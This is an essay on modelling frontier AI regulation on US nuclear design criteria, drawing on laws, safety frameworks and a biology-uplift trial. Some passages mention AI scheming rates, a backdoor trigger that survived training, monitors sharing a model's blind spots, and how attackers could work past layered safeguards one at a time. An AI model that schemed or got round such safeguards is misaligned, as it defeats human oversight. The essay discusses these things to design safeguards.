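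- Risks from frontier AI are changing quickly and nobody understands them well, so requirements have to be adaptable.
- Many safety practices are still immature, and a regulator that prescribed one now could easily choose badly.
- Frontier developers are in the best position to improve these practices, and would have less reason to do so under fixed rules.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they need close oversight.
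- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules.
- Frontier developers are large enough to cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

If one or more of these assumptions is wrong, Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable. They also concede that the mismatch of incentives doesn't clearly favor either approach, because a company that would interpret a principle in its own favor might also game a rule. The assumption that judging practices is easier than prescribing them seems to matter most, because regulators who can't judge a company's practices can't tell whether it has complied with a principle. Reviewers had much the same difficulty with GDC 3 before the Browns Ferry fire.

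Schuett and colleagues recommend setting principles before concrete rules, and they cite US nuclear regulation as a case that moved the other way, from concrete rules to a more principle-based approach. That fits the growing use of risk assessment, but not the history of the GDC. Most of the criteria were already written as goals in 1971, and the numerical limits for emergency cooling and the detailed fire rules came later. The nuclear record therefore supports their recommended order better than they suggest, although even the goals drew on years of licensing experience.

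*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) applies the approach to a proposed British regulator for frontier AI. Developers would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, take measures to prevent theft of their models, and give relevant information to regulators, users and companies that build on the models. The law would not prescribe how developers meet these requirements. It might apply to models whose training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual calculations), or to those within a factor of ten of the largest model at the time. The regulator would need considerable expertise and enforcement powers. The AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, might remain separate so that it could keep working with companies on research.

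These obligations are much broader than the GDC. The phrase "intolerable risks" has to cover nearly everything that Appendix A divides among 55 criteria, so the proposal is closer to Britain's nuclear regime, in which operators make the case that their plants are safe. The proposal also isn't independent support for starting with principles, because Anderljung co-wrote it as well as the papers on risk thresholds and on principles, and all three come from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The British government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but Ritchie and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that it had yet to act.

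### What current laws and proposals require

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve AI companies with their own safety policies in its December 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies METR first studied, in 2024, all use capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. Recent laws build on this practice but differ on whether a policy must be adequate or only made public.

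The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the layered structure of nuclear regulation. It applies extra obligations to general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The Act states most of these obligations as goals, without numerical limits.

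A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet the EU AI Act's requirements, much as an NRC regulatory guide does for NRC regulations. A developer may use another approach if it can show that the approach is adequate. Independent experts drafted the code in a process run by the European Commission's AI Office, with comments from companies and others. But under the code, each developer writes its own safety framework, including its own criteria for acceptable risk. The developer therefore sets much of what the NRC would set in a binding regulation such as Section 50.46.

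California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, counts three states with laws of this kind. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* objects that these laws "do not guarantee that frameworks meet a standard of adequacy". A company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The nuclear equivalent would be a plant whose owner wrote the principal design criteria with no GDC to set the minimum.

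METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows that a document can have the expected form without being adequate. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer, drawing primarily on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53 and company policies. METR warns that it does not believe the example "reduces risks to acceptable levels". However, the example may not fully comply with the EU code or SB 53, so it doesn't prove that either permits inadequate frameworks.

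At the federal level, ARI reports that Congress is weighing many measures and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for legislation. It also reports that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers have no goal or prescription to design for.

ARI's blueprint would have the government write minimum standards for every developer's safety framework. Each framework would have to cover five areas: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of control. For each area, the developer would explain how it evaluates the risk, at what threshold it must respond, and when it notifies the government. Examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework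 meets the minimum standards. The government could eventually share the checks on developers' compliance with accredited private firms, but it would always assess the frameworks itself.

This is close to the relation between the GDC and a plant's principal design criteria, but ARI would never let the standards reduce the margin of safety from one review to the next. The NRC faces no such restriction, and its July 2026 proposal would raise the dose limit in GDC 19. The blueprint also leaves most of the content of the standards to the future regulator, including what counts as adequate.

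### An illustration

ARI's five areas and the risk categories of Wasil and colleagues mostly list hazards, while the GDC mainly list functions and properties that protect against many hazards at once. AI requirements in the same form as the GDC would therefore look rather different. The table below is an illustration, not taken from any law or published proposal. In it, "weights" are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copied them could use them to run the model.

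Requirements this general would still need acceptance criteria and guidance. For the AI version of GDC 35, a regulator might require the developer to stop every copy of a model under its control within two minutes in 99 out of 100 unannounced drills (the figures are invented). A guide could describe an acceptable pair of shutdown systems. Two systems that depended on the same login service would not comply, just as two cooling pumps powered from one switchboard would not. For GDC 22, the guide might warn against relying only on a copy of the model to monitor it, since the copy could miss the same problems as the original.

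| Criterion | What it requires of a nuclear plant | Illustrative AI requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GDC 10 | The fuel must stay within specified limits in normal operation and expected disturbances | The model's behavior must stay within specified limits in normal use and under the misuse that the developer should expect |
| GDC 16 | The containment must form an essentially leak-tight barrier against uncontrolled releases for as long as accident conditions require | Barriers around the model must prevent the uncontrolled release of its weights for as long as they could enable severe harm |
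| GDC 22 | The protection system must use different designs or operating principles, as far as practical | The systems that monitor the model must use different methods, as far as practical, so that one weakness does not defeat them all |
| GDC 23 | The protection system must fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state | If monitoring fails, the model's access to tools and networks must change to a safe or otherwise acceptable state |
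| GDC 35 | Emergency cooling must prevent damage that would interfere with further cooling, even after a single failure | The developer must be able to stop or restrict the model quickly enough to prevent severe harm, even after a single failure |

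## Whether the conditions that make the criteria work hold for AI

The argument for writing AI requirements in the form of the GDC depends on five premises:

1. Regulators know the hazards of frontier AI well enough to list the protections it needs.
2. Requirements can apply to things that engineers design.
3. Developers can show that they comply.
4. Safeguards fail independently enough for redundancy to help.
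5. A regulator can judge the evidence.

None of these holds perfectly even for water-cooled reactors, so the comparison with AI is a matter of degree.

### Listing the hazards

Nearly all of the GDC guard against one kind of harm, the release of radioactive material, whereas the harms that AI might cause are much more varied. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find it unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify. Some researchers count only catastrophes, which one definition puts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Others include any ability of a model to help with weapons. A model that has learned a slightly wrong goal might do little harm in one setting and a great deal in another, and Feakins and colleagues ask when the flaw becomes a hazard and who decides.

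Mature industries also miss hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, trace modern aircraft failures to mistakes in identifying hazards and setting requirements. They know of no accident caused by software that departed from its specification. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Nuclear engineers reduce the problem by designing for worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, because a plant that survives it should survive smaller ones. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone could easily compile a set of worst cases for AI, because it can go wrong in too many different ways.

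But the GDC were incomplete too, and the AEC wrote them early in the industry's life. It issued the first draft in 1965, less than eight years after Shippingport, the first full-scale nuclear power plant in the United States, began producing electricity. In its notice of adoption, the AEC explained that it had left out some important matters because reviewers had not yet developed specific requirements for them or applied those requirements uniformly. It was also still considering whether to add criteria on industrial sabotage. GDC 2 allows for ignorance by requiring a plant to withstand the most severe natural events on record for its area, with a margin for the limited accuracy, quantity and time span of the records.

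An AI regulator could likewise start with a short list, publish the known gaps and require a margin. But the AEC's reviewers had examined a series of applications before they wrote their expectations down, and no regulator has a comparable record of reviews for frontier AI. The AEC also limited the binding criteria to plants similar to those it had already licensed, and only about half of the criteria suit other types of reactor. A list based on today's chatbots and coding agents might not suit their successors any better. The premise therefore seems to hold for a partial list that the regulator expects to revise often.

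### Attaching requirements to a learned system

GDC 35 applies to pumps, pipes and valves that an engineer has specified, but Judge and colleagues object that a model's behavior emerges from its training. High-reliability engineering practice strengthens this objection. The designer of a relief valve knows the pressure at which it must open and the conditions in which it will operate. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a general-purpose model, because customers value it largely for handling tasks that nobody foresaw. A list of forbidden behaviors doesn't solve the problem, because the developer must still show that the model will avoid them in situations unlike the tests. A model might refuse dangerous requests 9,999 times out of 10,000 in testing and still comply with one phrased in a way that no tester tried.

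GDC 11 does set a requirement on inherent behavior. The core's own physics must tend to counteract a sudden rise in the chain reaction. Designers can meet this requirement because they can calculate the effect from the fuel and the layout of the core, but AI developers have no theory for calculating from the training data how a model will respond to a new kind of request.

The best reply is to regulate the whole system around the model. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but examines software only as part of a function in a particular airplane. If engineers can't establish that one component is safe, they can add another to compensate, such as a simple, well-tested monitor called a guard. A reactor's protection system relies on only a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow, and shuts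 the reactor down if they leave a safe range.

Safety researchers have begun to apply this approach to AI. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes linked arguments about the model and about the system that uses it. The argument about the system covers redundancy, monitoring and human oversight. In research for the British nuclear regulator, the consultancy Adelard also treats AI as part of a larger system that includes people, data and the organization.

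A guard is most useful when checking a result is easier than producing it. A sensor can compare a temperature with a limit, but it is much harder to check whether a page of laboratory advice would help someone make a weapon. The guard may then have to be another trained model, whose behavior is just as hard to specify. The approach also assumes that the developer controls the surrounding system. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the company's safeguards.

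Requirements on access, emergency shutdown and protection of the weights can therefore be tied to designed parts nearly as well as they are in a nuclear plant, but requirements on the model's answers and actions can only partly be tied to such parts.

### Showing compliance: the example of biological weapons

Suppose a regulator required that a model not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. "Materially" would need a measurable limit, as "negligible" does in GDC 35.

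| Step | Emergency cooling | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The system must limit the reaction between cladding and water to "negligible amounts" | The model must not materially help a novice |
| Acceptance criterion | Hydrogen from the reaction must not exceed 0.01 of what would result if all the cladding around the fuel reacted | None agreed |
| Evidence | Calculations with an accident model that the regulator accepts | Tests of the AI model's knowledge, and trials in which novices do laboratory work with and without it |

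Developers' own thresholds can be just as vague. Habli and colleagues quote one from Google DeepMind that refers to "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats but gives no number for "significantly".

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models.

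For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Participants received objectives but no instructions and had to choose their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

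The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range included no effect.

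The trial can't show that the models gave no help, because too few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the control group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the main measure runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. A regulator could accept this result if it tolerated a threefold increase, but not if it tolerated only a twofold one. There is no agreed limit, and Hong and colleagues note the lack of consensus on what counts as meaningful help for a novice.

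An agreed ratio would still not determine the risk to the public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample limit of 1 in 10 million a year for the chance that a system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Suppose that 100 people a year attempted such an attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI (the figures are invented). A model that made success 1.4 times as likely would add a risk of 4 in 10,000 a year, which is 4,000 times the limit. If each attacker's chance without AI were 1 in a billion instead, the risk added by the same model would be below the limit. The trial gives a rough estimate of the ratio but does not measure the number of attackers or their chances of success without AI.

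Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between the claim a test measures and the claim someone wants to rely on, and require a theory to connect them. For cooling systems, experiments on how cladding becomes brittle at high temperatures provide much of that connection. The connection is weaker for the AI trial. Participants did not have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder than the trial. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze, and more skilled users might get more help. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

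The evidence also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial, and today's models are far more capable. A developer that releases several models a year can hardly run an eight-week trial on each. It could use occasional trials to calibrate faster tests, much as nuclear engineers check accident models against experiments. But the models in this trial outperformed experts on some written biology tests yet gave novices little measurable advantage in the laboratory, so high scores on the faster tests could be misleading.

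The AEC issued the limits in Section 50.46 about three years after it adopted GDC 35. A regulator could therefore adopt the AI requirement before it had a limit, but no trial could show that a model complied until the regulator set one.

### Redundancy and common causes

Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, so that this cause occurs 1 time in 1,000. The chance that both fail is then about 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009, or roughly 1 in 925, which is about 11 times as high as when the failures are independent. A third safeguard with the same weakness would lower this only to about 1 in 1,000. If all the failures had a shared cause, the second safeguard would not reduce the risk.

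*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely and seven conditions in which they might fail. It tentatively concludes that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation. For example, a sudden jump in capabilities could cause several techniques to fail at once. The paper also cites an experiment in which several standard training methods, even in combination, failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behavior from a model.

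Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring and governance controls, which most resemble the separate layers of protection in a nuclear plant. One of the shared conditions is that a developer may be unwilling to make the sacrifices that safety requires, which binding requirements could address directly. But a regulator could not safely assume that the remaining failures were independent. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that AI systems can fail in more varied ways than reactors, where successive layers of protection limit how far an accident progresses. For example, a thief who copied a model's weights would bypass every safeguard on the developer's servers.

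The calculation is even less reassuring when attackers are deliberate. If two safeguards fail together on 1 random attempt in 10,000, an attacker who automates 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the system's replies revealed which safeguard had blocked a request, an attacker could also work on the safeguards one at a time, finding a way past the first and keeping it while searching for a way past the second. That might take about 200 attempts on average instead of 10,000.

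The AEC left sabotage out of the GDC, so they offer little guidance on protecting AI systems from attackers. Nuclear regulators address sabotage separately through design-basis threats, which describe the attackers a plant must resist. An AI regulator could similarly specify an attacker's skill, budget and number of attempts.

The diversity that GDC 22 requires helps more with common causes of failure. In the biological weapons example, a developer's classifier and a DNA supplier's checks on its customers would work on different principles, so a cleverly worded prompt that might get past the classifier would not get an order past the supplier. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that such diversity improves reliability, but warn that it is very hard to say by how much. A regulator can therefore require diversity but should not accept a safety calculation that simply multiplies the failure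 rates.

Requiring a margin is another way to deal with dependence between safeguards. The 1967 draft called for a containment designed on the assumption that emergency cooling had failed. According to staff papers that the NRC later released, commenters called this inconsistent because the containment would not stay intact without that cooling. The staff changed the criterion, now GDC 50, to require a margin that accounts for degraded cooling. A developer could similarly design each safeguard on the assumption that the others were working poorly.

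### Judging the evidence

Many proposals would have developers present their evidence in a safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier AI focus too much on release. Developers argue that a finished model is safe because their tests found no serious problem. Aircraft engineers also test their designs, for example against bird strikes, but they argue mainly that their decisions throughout development reduced the chance of harm. Feakins and colleagues found that one published AI template puts test evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence is enough.

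They also consider the lack of established standards from which developers can derive safety requirements one of the biggest challenges for frontier AI. This favors criteria like the GDC, because with a list of required functions, both the developer and the reviewer would know what the safety case had to cover. The list would also limit what the developer could decide alone. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organization, that cut a measured rate of scheming, or covert pursuit of unintended goals, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the remaining risk. Under a binding criterion, the regulator would decide whether that rate was low enough.

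A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues cite the official review of the 2006 loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft as a warning of this. They acknowledge that critics see little robust evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation.

The best reply is that checking an argument takes less expertise than producing one. In the approach Buhl and colleagues describe, a reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case, and its explicit structure helps the reviewer find weak steps. Bloomfield and Rushby would add counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe, to offset confirmation bias. Both measures still require capable reviewers. Buhl and colleagues concede that regulators do not yet have enough capacity, and that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

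Reviewers also need access to the developer. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have tested models from leading companies before release. This work trains people a future regulator could hire, but testing a nearly finished model reveals little about how the company developed it. Feakins and colleagues find that most safety cases lack this information.

The evaluators also depend on the companies' cooperation and cannot stop a release. By contrast, federal law gives NRC inspectors access to plants, and the agency can order a reactor to shut down.
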